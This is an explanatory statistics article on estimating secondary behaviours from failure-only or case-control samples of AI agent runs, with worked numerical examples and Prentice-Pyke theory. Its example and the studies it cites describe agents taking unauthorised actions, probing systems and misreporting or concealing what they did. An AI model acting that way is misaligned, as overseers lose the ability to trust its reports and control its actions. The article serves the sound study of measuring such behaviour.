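# Estimating secondary behaviours of AI models from data collected only where a primary failure occurred

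## What does it mean to sample AI behaviour by its outcome?

Outcome-dependent sampling means collecting data so that a unit's chance of entering the dataset depends on what happened to it. Epidemiologists do this on purpose in case-control studies, where they recruit people with and without a disease and compare the histories of the two groups. When the disease is rare, this saves years of waiting for cases to appear. However, sick people are then far more common in the dataset than in the world, and any analysis has to allow for that.

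Much of the evidence on how AI systems misbehave comes from red teams (testers who try to make a system fail) and incident databases, which mostly keep the cases in which something went wrong. After gathering examples of one failure, analysts also count how often another behaviour occurred in them.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file system and a command line. A monitor flags every transcript in which the agent took an unauthorised action, and an analyst has the 1,200 flagged transcripts. In 500 of them, or 41.7%, the agent's closing report misstates what the agent did. The analyst's manager asks how often the agent misreports its actions in general. The true figure is 6% in the invented population set out below, so an answer of "about 42% of the time" would be roughly seven times too high.

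Developers care about both behaviours. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped a planned model after it acted beyond the scope of its tasks and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

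### Notation

The unit of analysis is the run, which is one use of the model from input to final output. The target population is every run that a claim is meant to cover, such as all runs in a month of deployment. Four variables describe each run.

- D is the primary failure, the event that brings a run into the dataset. D = 1 if it occurred and 0 if not. For the analyst it is an unauthorised action.
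- Y is the secondary behaviour, some other behaviour recorded on the same runs. Here Y = 1 if the closing report misstates what the agent did.
- X stands for the covariates, recorded features of the run such as task type or tool access. In the example X = 1 if the agent had write access, that is, permission to change files.
- S is the inclusion indicator. S = 1 if the run is in the dataset.

The words "primary" and "secondary" come from medicine. Sofer, Cornelis and colleagues (2014) explain in *Control Function Assisted IPW Estimation with a Secondary Outcome in Case-Control Studies* that investigators design a case-control study around a single primary outcome and usually record other, secondary outcomes too. An analysis of the secondary outcomes can be wrong if it ignores how participants were selected.

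Three numbers describe how the dataset relates to the population. The failure rate π is the share of the target population in which D = 1. The sampling fraction f1 is the share of all failures that enter the dataset, and f0 is the share of all non-failures that do. If f1 and f0 are equal, and nothing else about a run affects its inclusion, the dataset is an ordinary random sample. The analyst's monitor catches every failure and nobody saved the other transcripts, so the dataset is a failure-only sample, with f1 = 1 and f0 = 0. Intermediate designs are also common. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests choosing transcripts for close reading from each score category, such as pass and fail, which will usually make f1 and f0 unequal but keep both above zero.

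Under the stricter definition in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding, 2010), sampling is outcome-dependent when the outcome D and selection S remain associated whichever other variables the analyst holds fixed. If a company keeps more transcripts from runs with write access, and failures are also more common in those runs, the sampling doesn't meet this definition, because D and S are no longer associated among runs with the same access. Selection by the monitor does meet it, because D and S are still associated in that comparison.

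Didelez and colleagues name two consequences. First, the sample carries information only about runs with S = 1, so the overall frequency of the outcome, π, is not identified, which means that even an unlimited number of flagged transcripts would not determine it. Second, looking only at included units can create associations that the population does not have. In their example, if people with a risk factor and people with an unrelated disease are both more likely to appear in some database, the risk factor and the disease will typically look connected inside it.

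### A population with known answers

An invented population lets us check every estimate against the truth. It has 100,000 runs, half of them with write access. The agent misreports in 2,000 runs without write access and 4,000 runs with it. The risk of an unauthorised action differs across the four combinations of write access and misreporting.

| Write access (X) | Misreporting (Y) | Runs | Failure risk | Failures (D = 1) |
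|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48,000 | 0.5% | 240 |
| 1 | 0 | 46,000 | 1% | 460 |
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |
| All | All | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 |

Misreporting occurs in 6,000 of the 100,000 runs (6%), but in 100 + 400 = 500 of the 1,200 failures (41.7%). The rate among failures is nearly seven times the overall rate, even if every transcript is read correctly. At either level of access, a run with misreporting is ten times as likely as a run without it to contain an unauthorised action, so misreporting runs are overrepresented among the failures.

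Medicine has the same problem. *A general semi-parametric approach to the analysis of genetic association studies* gives the example of a genetic study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in which every case has the disease and every control has normal lungs. Other measurements of lung function can then be distributed very differently in the study than in the general population.

### Three questions about the secondary behaviour

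The question "How often does the agent misreport?" can mean at least three things. P(Y = 1 | D = 1) denotes the probability that Y = 1 given that D = 1.

- How common is Y among failures? This is P(Y = 1 | D = 1), which is 41.7% in the example.
- How common is Y among all runs? This is P(Y = 1), which is 6%.
- How does Y vary with X among all runs? This compares P(Y = 1 | X = 1) with P(Y = 1 | X = 0), which are 8% and 4%.

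The analyst can answer the question about failures simply by counting. It is a perfectly good question, and anyone deciding how far to trust an agent's own account of an incident should ask it. The manager, though, asked about all runs, and the figure for all runs is a weighted average:

P(Y = 1) = π × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + (1 − π) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.012 × 0.417 + 0.988 × 0.056 = 0.06. The flagged transcripts supply only the 0.417. Both π and the 5.6% rate of misreporting among non-failures must come from other data, and the non-failures have 98.8% of the weight in this average.

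Adding some non-failures does not fix the raw percentage either. If the analyst keeps all 1,200 failures and draws 1% of the 98,800 non-failures at random, the dataset holds 2,188 runs, of which about 555 (25.4%) involve misreporting. The agent's behaviour has not changed, so the percentage differs only because f0 does.

The gap in misreporting between runs with and without write access is also larger among the failures. Misreporting occurs in 46.5% of failed runs with write access and 29.4% of those without it, a gap of 17 percentage points, compared with four in the population.

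Published figures on misreporting correspond to different items on this list and are easily confused. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents ordinary tasks and injected harmless errors, such as a missing file or a web page that would not load. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent responded with at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents disclosed only about half of these behaviours in their final reports. This disclosure rate covers only runs in which a failure occurred, and it is a share of behaviours rather than of runs, since an affected run had two such behaviours on average.

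A further problem is that Jha and colleagues' measure of disclosure is undefined in the other 703 runs, because an agent cannot conceal an unsafe act it never committed. A secondary behaviour can have a rate among all runs only if it can occur whether or not the primary failure did, such as a false statement anywhere in the closing report. Their taxonomy does include false or unsupported claims, but as one of the thirteen unsafe behaviours, so they are part of D.

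*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also uses failures as the denominator. Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and they were misleading about it in 59% to 96% of those runs, depending on the model. Because this failure is so common, the share among failures cannot differ as much from the overall share as it does when π is 1.2%, but the two are still different quantities.

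Trends can mislead in the same way, because a problem's share of failures can rise even as the agent improves. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done, drawn from 20,574 real coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.58% of the episodes, and this share grew over time while the overall rate of episodes per user turn fell. To use invented figures, if that rate halved while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose from 20% to 30%, visible self-reporting problems per turn would fall by a quarter.

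*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the manager's question. It uses two separate collections. The first, meant to show what false reporting looks like, starts from cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting and keeps those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it. Because every report in this collection was selected for being unfaithful, the collection can't be used to estimate prevalence. To measure prevalence, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from a public collection of coding sessions and took one report from each session that had one, which left 435 usable reports. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

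The 37.24% is the share of reports with any unfaithful claim, challenged or not, while the 22.58% is the share of developers' objections that concerned self-reporting. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that agents misreport less when something has gone wrong. Even the random sample represents only sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging.

The surest way to answer all three questions is to record every run. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) use a cohort study, a method from epidemiology in which researchers enrol a defined group and follow every member. They gave 200 agents 18 tasks each and logged all 3,600 runs. Agents opened files they did not need in 834 runs (23%) and went outside their assigned folder or otherwise probed the system in 641 (18%). Both percentages have a known denominator. Jiang and Colditz argue that incident reports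 without a defined population at risk yield neither rates nor valid comparisons. Some compilers of incidents agree. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that none of its counts estimates prevalence, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes its 18 incidents as selected by outcome.

### Odds ratios and likelihood

Two statistical tools can recover some information from samples of this kind. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. In runs with write access, misreporting has a probability of 8% and odds of 4,000 to 46,000, or 0.087. Without write access, the odds are 2,000 to 48,000, or 0.042. The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, which is 2.09 here. A ratio of 1 means no association. The ratio is the same if the variables are swapped, so that the odds of write access are compared between runs with and without misreporting.

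In their cohort, Jiang and Colditz estimate that the odds of probing were 1.96 times higher once an agent had opened an unneeded file earlier in the task (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjusting for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. This does not mean probing was 1.96 times as likely, because odds and probabilities are close only for rare events. For an event with a probability of 18%, an odds ratio of 1.96 raises the probability to about 30%, whereas doubling it would give 36%.

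What makes the odds ratio valuable here is the way sampling fractions drop out of it. Take the association between write access and the primary failure. The population has 860 failures and 49,140 non-failures with write access, and 340 failures and 49,660 non-failures without it. The odds ratio is

(860 × 49,660) / (340 × 49,140) = 2.56

If the collector keeps every failure but only 1% of the non-failures, both non-failure counts shrink by the same factor. One is in the numerator of the odds ratio and the other is in the denominator, so the ratio is still 2.56. The apparent failure risk with write access, however, rises from 1.72% to about 64%. As Didelez and colleagues note, the odds ratio and quantities computed from it are the only measures of association that do not depend on how common each variable is overall. The factors cancel only if the collector chooses runs without regard to write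 access, both within the failures and within the non-failures. The collector must also keep some non-failures, because with f0 = 0 both non-failure counts become zero and the ratio cannot be computed.

Among the 1,200 failures alone, the odds ratio between write access and misreporting is 2.09, the same as in the population, because the example assumes that write access doubles the failure risk whether or not the agent misreports. With other risks, the two odds ratios could differ.

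Likelihood is a way of choosing between possible values of an unknown quantity. Suppose that an agent misreports in 3 of 10 randomly chosen runs. The probability of getting exactly 3 would be about 27% if the true rate were 30%, and about 6% if the true rate were 10%. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown rate, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the rate that makes it largest, here 30%.

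The likelihood has to match how the analyst collected the data. An analyst who picks runs without regard to outcome and then watches for failures needs the prospective likelihood, which is built from the probability of the outcome given the recorded features. In the example, P(D = 1 | X = 1) is 1.72%. An analyst who starts from failures and non-failures and then looks back at their features needs the retrospective likelihood, which is built from the probability of the features given the outcome. In the example, P(X = 1 | D = 1) is 71.7%. Fitting a prospective model to runs collected by outcome is, strictly speaking, a mistake, but it is harmless for the odds ratio between the primary outcome and its covariates. *Retrospective-prospective symmetry in the likelihood and Bayesian analysis of case-control studies* (2012) credits this result to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke.

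## What does the Prentice-Pyke result show about the primary failure?

The Prentice-Pyke result concerns logistic regression, a model in which the log odds of an outcome equal an intercept plus the sum of each recorded feature multiplied by its slope. An analyst who has sampled failures and non-failures separately can fit this model as if the runs had been sampled at random, and the slopes and their standard errors will still be right. Only the intercept will be wrong, and the analyst can correct it if the failure rate is known.

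With one feature the model is

log [P(D = 1 | X = x) / P(D = 0 | X = x)] = α + βx

where log is the natural logarithm. The intercept α is the log odds of failure when x = 0. The slope β is the change in the log odds when x rises by 1, so e^β is the odds ratio. In the invented population α is log(340/49,660) = −4.98 and β is 0.94, and e^β is the odds ratio of 2.56 between write access and an unauthorised action.

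### From Cornfield to Prentice and Pyke

*A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis* (2026) traces the idea back to a 1951 paper by Jerome Cornfield, who worked with a two-by-two table of exposure and disease. The odds ratio in that table is the same whichever variable comes first, so a study that starts from people who are sick can still estimate it. When the disease is rare, the odds ratio is also close to the ratio of the two risks. In the invented population, the risk ratio is 1.72% / 0.68% = 2.53 and the odds ratio is 2.56.

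Tables stop working when there are many features to account for. Breslow and Day (1980) point out in *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata* that the cells become so small that many contain only cases or only controls. A regression avoids this by combining information across cells, but researchers had developed logistic regression for cohort studies, where the disease is the random outcome. In a case-control study, researchers select people by disease status, so the features are random instead.

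Anderson (1972) found that the logistic fit still gives the right answer for features with a limited set of values, and Mantel (1973) gave a short argument from conditional probabilities. Farewell (1979), in *Some Results on the Estimation of Logistic Models Based on Retrospective Data*, clarified the motivation for this method and discussed a rival based on a conditional likelihood. The rival method treats the pooled feature records as fixed and computes the probability that the failures have the particular records they do. The calculation covers every way of choosing the failures from the sample, and with 1,200 failures in 2,400 runs, the number of ways has more than 700 digits. In large samples, the conditional method's answer is almost certain to be close to that of the ordinary fit.

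Prentice and Pyke (1979) established the general case in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*. They started from a logistic model for the disease, worked out what it implies for the features of people with and without the disease, and showed that the ordinary logistic fit gives the correct odds ratios and large-sample variances. Anderson's version is enough for write access, which takes two values, but a continuous feature such as prompt length needs Prentice and Pyke's.

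According to King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, econometricians usually cite Manski and Lerman (1977) for the intercept correction instead of Prentice and Pyke. Manski and Lerman in turn credit Daniel McFadden, who had suggested it in an unpublished comment.

### The derivation

Start with the logistic model above and apply Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of failure given the features into the probability of the features given failure:

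P(X = x | D = 1) = P(D = 1 | X = x) × P(X = x) / π

P(X = x | D = 0) = P(D = 0 | X = x) × P(X = x) / (1 − π)

Now divide the top line by the bottom one. The term P(X = x), which describes how common each kind of run is, cancels:

P(X = x | D = 1) / P(X = x | D = 0) = e^(α + βx) × (1 − π) / π

*Inference for case-control studies with incident and prevalent cases* (2018) calls this an exponential tilting model. The distribution of features among failed runs is the distribution among other runs multiplied by a factor that changes exponentially with x. In the example, 71.7% of failures and 49.7% of non-failures have write access, a ratio of 1.44, while 28.3% of failures and 50.3% of non-failures lack it, a ratio of 0.56. Dividing the first ratio by the second, before rounding, gives 2.56 again.

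The slope β therefore determines how the features of failures differ from those of non-failures, and a sample from each group is enough to estimate it. The intercept α appears only in combination with π, and no amount of data from the two groups can separate them, because a higher α with a suitably higher π would produce exactly the same groups.

The remaining step is to see what the logistic model looks like inside the dataset. A failure enters with probability f1 and a non-failure with probability f0, whatever their features. By Bayes' rule again,

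P(D = 1 | X = x, S = 1) = f1 × P(D = 1 | X = x) / [f1 × P(D = 1 | X = x) + f0 × P(D = 0 | X = x)]

The odds of failure among sampled runs are thus f1/f0 times the odds in the population. Taking logs gives

log odds of failure in the sample = α + log(f1/f0) + βx

This is still a logistic model. Sampling by D adds log(f1/f0) to the intercept and does not change the slope. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) and Breslow and Day both derive the result this way, and the same algebra works for any number of features.

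### A check on the running example

Suppose the analyst keeps all 1,200 failures and draws 1,200 comparison runs at random from the 98,800 non-failures. Then f1 = 1 and f0 = 1,200/98,800, or about 1.2%. On average, the comparison runs split as shown here.

| Write access (X) | Failures | Comparison runs | Failure share in sample | Failure risk in population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 | 603.2 | 36.0% | 0.68% |
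| 1 | 860 | 596.8 | 59.0% | 1.72% |

The failure shares in the sample cannot be used as estimates of risk, but the odds ratio is (860 × 603.2) / (340 × 596.8) = 2.56, the same as in the population. The intercept in the sample is log(340/603.2) = −0.57, which is 4.41 higher than the population's −4.98. This difference equals log(f1/f0) = log(82.3).

Any single sample will differ a little from these averages. For a two-by-two table, the large-sample standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. Here it is 0.086, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 2.16 to 3.03. Using all 98,800 non-failures would reduce the standard error to 0.064 and narrow the interval to 2.25 to 2.90, but the analyst would have to read 100,000 transcripts instead of 2,400.

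King and Zeng recommend this trade for studies of war, where events are rare. In their data on pairs of countries since the Second World War, the pair was at war in only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations. They suggest collecting every event and, as a rough guide, no more than two to five times as many non-events, since each further non-event adds less information. In the example, 6,000 comparison runs would reduce the standard error to 0.069, and adding the other 92,800 would reduce it only to 0.064.

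### Why the two likelihoods agree

The derivation so far assumes that each run is included independently of the others. But the analyst decided in advance to draw 1,200 comparison runs, so including one slightly lowers the chance of including another. Breslow and Day note that these small dependencies require a more complicated theory.

The correct likelihood is the retrospective one, which multiplies P(X = x | D = 1) across the failures and P(X = x | D = 0) across the comparison runs, where x is each run's observed features. This looks much harder to use than a logistic regression, because it involves the whole distribution of the features. With a dozen features, some continuous, hardly anyone could write down a credible model of that distribution.

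Prentice and Pyke's way round this is to rewrite the two probabilities. Bunea and Barbu (2009), in *Dimension reduction and variable selection in case control studies*, set it out for groups of equal size:

P(X = x | D = 1) = 2 × p(x) × q(x)

P(X = x | D = 0) = 2 × [1 − p(x)] × q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of failure in the sample, and it follows the logistic model with the shifted intercept. The distribution of the features in an even mixture of failures and non-failures is q(x). Multiplying over all runs splits the retrospective likelihood into two factors: the ordinary prospective likelihood, which contains only the intercept and slopes, and a factor that contains only q.

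If the two factors were unrelated, the analyst could maximise them separately. Maximising the prospective factor would give the ordinary logistic regression estimates, and maximising the other would give an estimate of q that puts equal weight on every sampled run.

However, the factors are linked, because each of the two rewritten probabilities has to sum to one over all values of x, which forces the average of p(x) under q to equal one half. The separate maxima satisfy this constraint because the fitted probabilities from a logistic regression with an intercept add up to the number of failures in the data. In the example, they add up to 860 + 340 = 1,200 over 2,400 runs, an average of one half. The separate maxima are therefore also the joint maximum.

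This depends on leaving q unrestricted. An analyst who assumed that the features follow a normal distribution, for example, could not put equal weight on every sampled run, and the two estimates of β would generally differ.

With a single yes-or-no feature, the two fits agree because both compute the odds ratio, and its standard error of 0.086, from the same four counts.

The standard error of the intercept does not carry over as directly. *Local central limit theorems, the high-order correlations of rejective sampling* notes that the intercept's variance has one form in Prentice and Pyke's retrospective model and another when the cases and controls come from a fixed cohort. In the example, ordinary software would report a standard error of 0.068 for the sample intercept, but the correct figure with both group sizes fixed at 1,200 is 0.054.

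Byrne and Dawid give a more general explanation in *Retrospective-prospective symmetry in the likelihood and Bayesian analysis of case-control studies*. The prospective and retrospective likelihoods both contain the odds ratio. In a logistic model with unrestricted features, knowing how common each feature is, or how common failure is, does not limit the possible values of the odds ratio. They prove that whenever a model has these properties, the two likelihoods rank those values identically. The same holds in a Bayesian analysis with suitable prior distributions.

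The guarantee covers only odds ratios and quantities computed from them. Byrne and Dawid give the correlation coefficient between two normally distributed variables as an example of a quantity it does not cover, since regressing either variable on the other is not enough to recover the correlation.

Their proof also covers some outcomes with more than two categories. If a red team grades runs as no failure, minor failure or severe failure and samples by grade, it can use a multinomial logistic model, which gives each grade its own intercept and slopes. The cumulative logit model, a popular choice for ordered grades, lacks the property the proof requires.

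Analysts with hundreds of recorded features often add a penalty that shrinks the slopes towards zero. Bunea and Barbu prove that the penalised retrospective and prospective fits coincide as long as the penalty leaves the intercept alone. Byrne and Dawid add that this applies to the estimates but not to their covariance matrix, so analysts can't carry over the standard errors in the same way.

### Recovering the failure risk

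Slopes are enough to tell whether write access goes with more unauthorised actions. Estimating the risk of a run with write access also requires the intercept, which has to come from outside information. For this reason, *A Novel Approach for Data Integration with Multiple Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025), which combines results from several studies, has to modify its equations for case-control studies.

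The missing information is the failure rate π. If the sample has n1 failures and n0 comparison runs, then

f1/f0 = (n1/n0) × (1 − π)/π

and the corrected intercept is

α = sample intercept − log [(n1/n0) × (1 − π)/π]

King and Zeng call this prior correction. In the example, n1/n0 is 1 and π is 1.2%, so the analyst subtracts log(82.3) = 4.41 from −0.57 and gets back −4.98. Converting the log odds to probabilities gives failure risks of 0.68% without write access and 1.72% with it, which are the true values.

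The failure rate can come from a complete count or from a random sample of runs checked only for the failure. A monitor that screens every run and misses no failures gives a complete count, 1,200 failures in 100,000 runs, if the company also keeps the total number of runs, which many collections of failures lack.

When failures are rare, the estimated risks change almost in proportion to any error in π. If the analyst wrongly took π to be 2.4%, the estimated risks would be 1.37% and 3.42%, roughly double the true values. The odds ratio would remain 2.56, because π affects only the intercept. An analyst who knows only a range for π can report a range of risks, using methods King and Zeng developed in separate work.

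A known failure rate also opens up some causal questions. *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* (2026) uses it to estimate the probability of necessity, the chance that a failure in an exposed case would not have happened without the exposure. Suppose that the company had assigned write access at random and that write access never prevents a failure. The probability would be

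(0.012 − 0.0068) / (0.012 × 0.717) = 60%

So about 60% of the failures in runs with write access would not have occurred without it. The 71.7% in the denominator comes directly from the sampled failures, but the other two numbers depend on π.

### Conditions

The dataset must contain both failures and non-failures, because log(f1/f0) is infinite when f0 is zero. Researchers can still answer some narrower questions with a failure-only sample.

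Inclusion must also depend on D alone. Suppose the monitor catches every failure in runs with write access but only half of those without it. The sample then has 170 failures without write access instead of 340, and the odds ratio comes out at 5.11, twice its true value. Nothing in the regression output would look wrong. Breslow and Day allow the sampling fractions to differ between strata, such as types of task, if the analysis gives each stratum its own intercept. Within a stratum, the fractions must not vary with the features whose slopes the analyst wants to estimate.

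This condition is easy to break by accident. King and Zeng describe a study that takes liver cancer patients from a local hospital and controls from the whole US population. The patients all sought care, found the right specialist and took the right tests, but the controls need not have done so. Such a study could not separate the causes of liver cancer from the causes of going to the hospital. Comparing failures from a red team's staged tasks with ordinary customer sessions would carry the same risk.

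Finally, the failure model has to be logistic. This always holds for a single yes-or-no feature, because an intercept and a slope can reproduce any two failure risks. For a numerical feature such as prompt length, it requires assuming that each extra word multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. King and Zeng note that if this assumption is wrong, the ordinary fit with a corrected intercept is slightly less robust than a fit that reweights the sample to match the population.

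#### Other link functions

The link function is the transformation that connects a probability to the intercept and slopes. Logistic regression uses the log odds, and probit regression uses the bell curve. Sampling failures and comparison runs separately changes the probit slopes but not the logistic ones, even though the two models usually give such similar fitted probabilities that analysts often treat them as interchangeable. In the invented population, the probit slope for write access is 0.35. In the sample of 1,200 failures and 1,200 comparison runs from the same agent, it is 0.59. The risk ratio also changes, from 2.53 to 1.64. *Linear Model and Extensions* cites a proof by Kagan (2001) that the logistic link is the only one whose slopes are unaffected by this kind of sampling.

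A probit model can still be used if it is corrected for the sampling. Sampling by outcome adds log(f1/f0) to the log odds, whatever model produced them. Lee, Scott and Wild, in *Efficient estimation in multi-phase case-control studies*, therefore convert the model's failure probability to log odds and add the sampling term there. Fitting a probit model as though the sample were random omits this correction.

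#### Restricted features

Sometimes the analyst knows something about the distribution of X. *A semiparametric efficient estimator in case-control studies* (Ma, 2010) covers genetic studies in which a person's genes and environment are independent in the population and the genes follow a distribution of known form. Ordinary logistic regression remains valid, but it ignores the information about the slopes in the distribution of the features, so it no longer makes the best use of the data, as Ma's estimator does. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a company that assigns write access by coin flip, independently of the task.

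Extra assumptions about X can also bias the estimates. If the features are normally distributed with the same spread among failures and non-failures, the logistic model holds exactly, and the analyst can estimate the slopes from group averages more precisely than with logistic regression. Breslow and Day warn that this method can be severely biased when the features are not normal, and they advise assuming as little as possible about them. That advice seems right for records of AI runs, where most features are categories or yes-or-no flags.

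#### The outcome has to be the one that determined sampling

The theorem concerns D, the outcome on which the collector sampled. The shift of log(f1/f0) is the same for every run because one sampling fraction applies to all failures and another to all non-failures. Misreporting has no such pair of fractions, because the chance that a run with misreporting enters the dataset depends on whether it also contains an unauthorised action. King and Zeng therefore warn against using a feature from such a sample as the outcome of a new regression without special precautions.

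## Why does the result not extend to a second behaviour?

The analyst now has 1,200 failures and 1,200 comparison runs, and a logistic regression of unauthorised actions on write access gives the right odds ratio. The transcripts are already labelled for misreporting, so the analyst can run the same regression with misreporting as the outcome, but this gives an odds ratio of 2.92 when the population value is 2.09. Misreporting also occurs in 23.6% of the sampled runs, when the true figure is 6%.

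Standard statistical software would give this odds ratio a 95% confidence interval of 2.34 to 3.64, which already excludes the true value. A larger sample would not help, because it would only narrow the interval around 2.92.

This problem is common in medical research. *Modeling Secondary Phenotypes Conditional on Genotypes in Case–Control Studies* (Brownstein, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a study that recruited people with and without a chronic jaw disorder. It looks for genetic variants associated with the number of other pain conditions these people have. A sample chosen by whether people have one painful disorder is unlikely to be representative for the others.

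### The distortion formula

Because f1 applies to failures and f0 to non-failures, the overall chance that a run with X = x and Y = y enters the dataset is

g(x, y) = f1 × P(D = 1 | x, y) + f0 × P(D = 0 | x, y) = f0 + (f1 − f0) × P(D = 1 | x, y)

In the example, f1 is 1 and f0 is about 0.012. Multiplying each population count by its g gives the average make-up of the sample.

| Write access (X) | Misreporting (Y) | Runs in population | Chance of inclusion g(x, y) | Runs in sample |
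|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48,000 | 1.71% | 820.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 46,000 | 2.20% | 1,013.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 6.15% | 123.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 11.09% | 443.7 |

The odds ratio in the sample is the population odds ratio with each count multiplied by its own g, so

sample odds ratio = population odds ratio × g(1,1) g(0,0) / [g(1,0) g(0,1)]

With the numbers above, the factor is 1.398, and 2.09 × 1.398 = 2.92. The sampling fractions cancel when the outcome is D, but they don't cancel here because there are four different multipliers.

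In the example, write access multiplies the failure risk by a = 2 and misreporting multiplies it by b = 10, starting from p = 0.5% with neither. For any risks of this form, the top of the distortion factor minus the bottom equals

f0 × (f1 − f0) × p × (a − 1) × (b − 1)

When failures are oversampled, the sample odds ratio is too high if write access and misreporting are both associated with more failures, and too low if one is associated with more failures and the other with fewer. It is correct if either leaves the failure risk unchanged. The bias is smaller when the association is weaker. If misreporting multiplied the risk by five instead of ten, the sample odds ratio would be about 2.7.

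Tissier (2018), in *Statistical methods for the analysis of complex omics data*, describes a similar pattern in genetics. Citing Monsees and colleagues (2009), Tissier says the bias depends on how common the primary condition is and how strongly it is associated with the secondary trait and with the genetic marker. Rare failures can still cause bias, because a sample that is half failures contains many of them however rare they are in deployment. If every failure risk in the example were a hundred times smaller, the distortion factor would still be 1.40.

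### Selection on a common effect

The same mechanism can produce an association where the population has none. Suppose the four failure risks are unchanged but misreporting occurs in 6% of runs at both levels of write access, so the true odds ratio is 1. The population then has 1,155 failures. A sample of these and an equal number of comparison runs gives an odds ratio of 1.39 (95% confidence interval about 1.14 to 1.71), so the analyst would report a statistically significant link between write access and misreporting that does not exist.

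Write access and misreporting each make a failure more likely, and the sample heavily overrepresents failures. Both features are therefore more common in the half of the sample that failed than in the half that did not, so they look related when the two halves are combined.

Didelez and colleagues show how to find such problems from a diagram. Each variable is a point, with arrows running from causes to effects.

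The mechanical part of reading the diagram is to keep only the variables in question, including S, the indicator of inclusion, and everything upstream of them. The next steps are to draw a line between any two variables with arrows into the same third variable, and then to remove the arrowheads. For the AI agent, the arrows run from X to D, from Y to D and from D to S. Because X and Y both point at D, the procedure joins them with a line, which represents the spurious association from the last example.

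### When the odds ratio survives

Didelez and colleagues prove that the odds ratio between two yes-or-no variables carries over from the sample to the population if at least one of two conditions holds. Stated for X and Y, they are:

- S is unrelated to Y among runs with the same X; or
- S is unrelated to X among runs with the same Y.

In the diagram, the first condition holds if every path from S to Y passes through X, and the second holds if every path from S to X passes through Y. The running example fails both because S has paths through D that lead directly to X and to Y.

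Reversing the arrow between D and Y doesn't help. An agent may well misreport to cover up something unauthorised it has done, in which case the failure comes first, but the path from S through D to Y is still there. The distortion formula also stays the same, because it contains only the failure risk at each combination of X and Y, whatever produced that risk.

Since inclusion depends only on D, each condition translates into a statement about the primary failure, and this gives two safe cases.

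**D is unrelated to Y given X.** If misreporting runs are no more likely than others to contain a failure once write access is held fixed, then g(1,1) = g(1,0) and g(0,1) = g(0,0), and the distortion factor is 1. The odds ratio is then preserved, and the sampled misreporting rates at each level of access, 8% and 4%, are also correct. The overall rate is still wrong, because runs with write access are overrepresented among failures. If the risks were 1.72% with write access and 0.68% without, regardless of misreporting, the raw percentage would be 6.4% instead of 6%. *Genome-wide analysis in multiple-case families*, a study of blood fats and DNA in families, makes the corresponding point that naive and corrected analyses give similar results when the primary and secondary traits are unassociated.

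**D is unrelated to X given Y.** If write access makes no difference to the failure risk once misreporting is held fixed, then g(1,1) = g(0,1) and g(1,0) = g(0,0), and the factor is again 1. In effect, the collector has sampled runs by whether they involve misreporting, so the Prentice-Pyke result applies to Y, but it preserves only the odds ratio. If the failure risks were 8.3% with misreporting and 0.74% without, at both levels of access, the sample would show misreporting in 29.6% of runs with write access and 16.8% of runs without it. These rates are far above the true 8% and 4%, but their odds ratio is still the true 2.09.

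The analyst can check for both cases by regressing D on X and Y together. The sample is valid for this regression because D is the outcome that determined inclusion. In the running example, the odds ratios are about 11 for misreporting and 2 for write access, so neither case applies. An odds ratio near 1 would be encouraging, but a small sample could easily produce one despite a real association.

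Didelez and colleagues present their conditions as both necessary and sufficient, but they require the odds ratio to be the same among the excluded runs too. An analyst who has only the included runs can sometimes get the right answer by luck. For example, the 1,200 failures on their own also have an odds ratio of 2.09.

#### Other covariates

Adjusting for a third variable can make one of the conditions hold. Suppose that difficult tasks lead to both misreporting and unauthorised actions, which are otherwise unconnected once write access is held fixed. Misreporting then predicts unauthorised actions in the data as a whole but not among tasks of equal difficulty. If the analyst includes difficulty in the regression, selecting only cases with unauthorised actions does not bias the odds ratio between write access and misreporting at a given difficulty. Didelez and colleagues call such variables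 "bias-breaking".

They give an example from fertility research. Some studies recruit women who became pregnant during a certain period and ask how long it took. Among these women, those who took longer must have started trying earlier, when smoking habits or precautions against toxic substances may have been different. Exposure and time to pregnancy can then be associated even if neither affects the other. Controlling for when each woman started trying can remove the problem, provided that the start date does not help predict how long it takes to become pregnant once exposure and other relevant factors are known.

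If the company matches each failure with a comparison run on the same type of task, inclusion in the sample depends on task type as well as on D. The analyst must then include task type in the analysis, even if it is unrelated to write access in the population.

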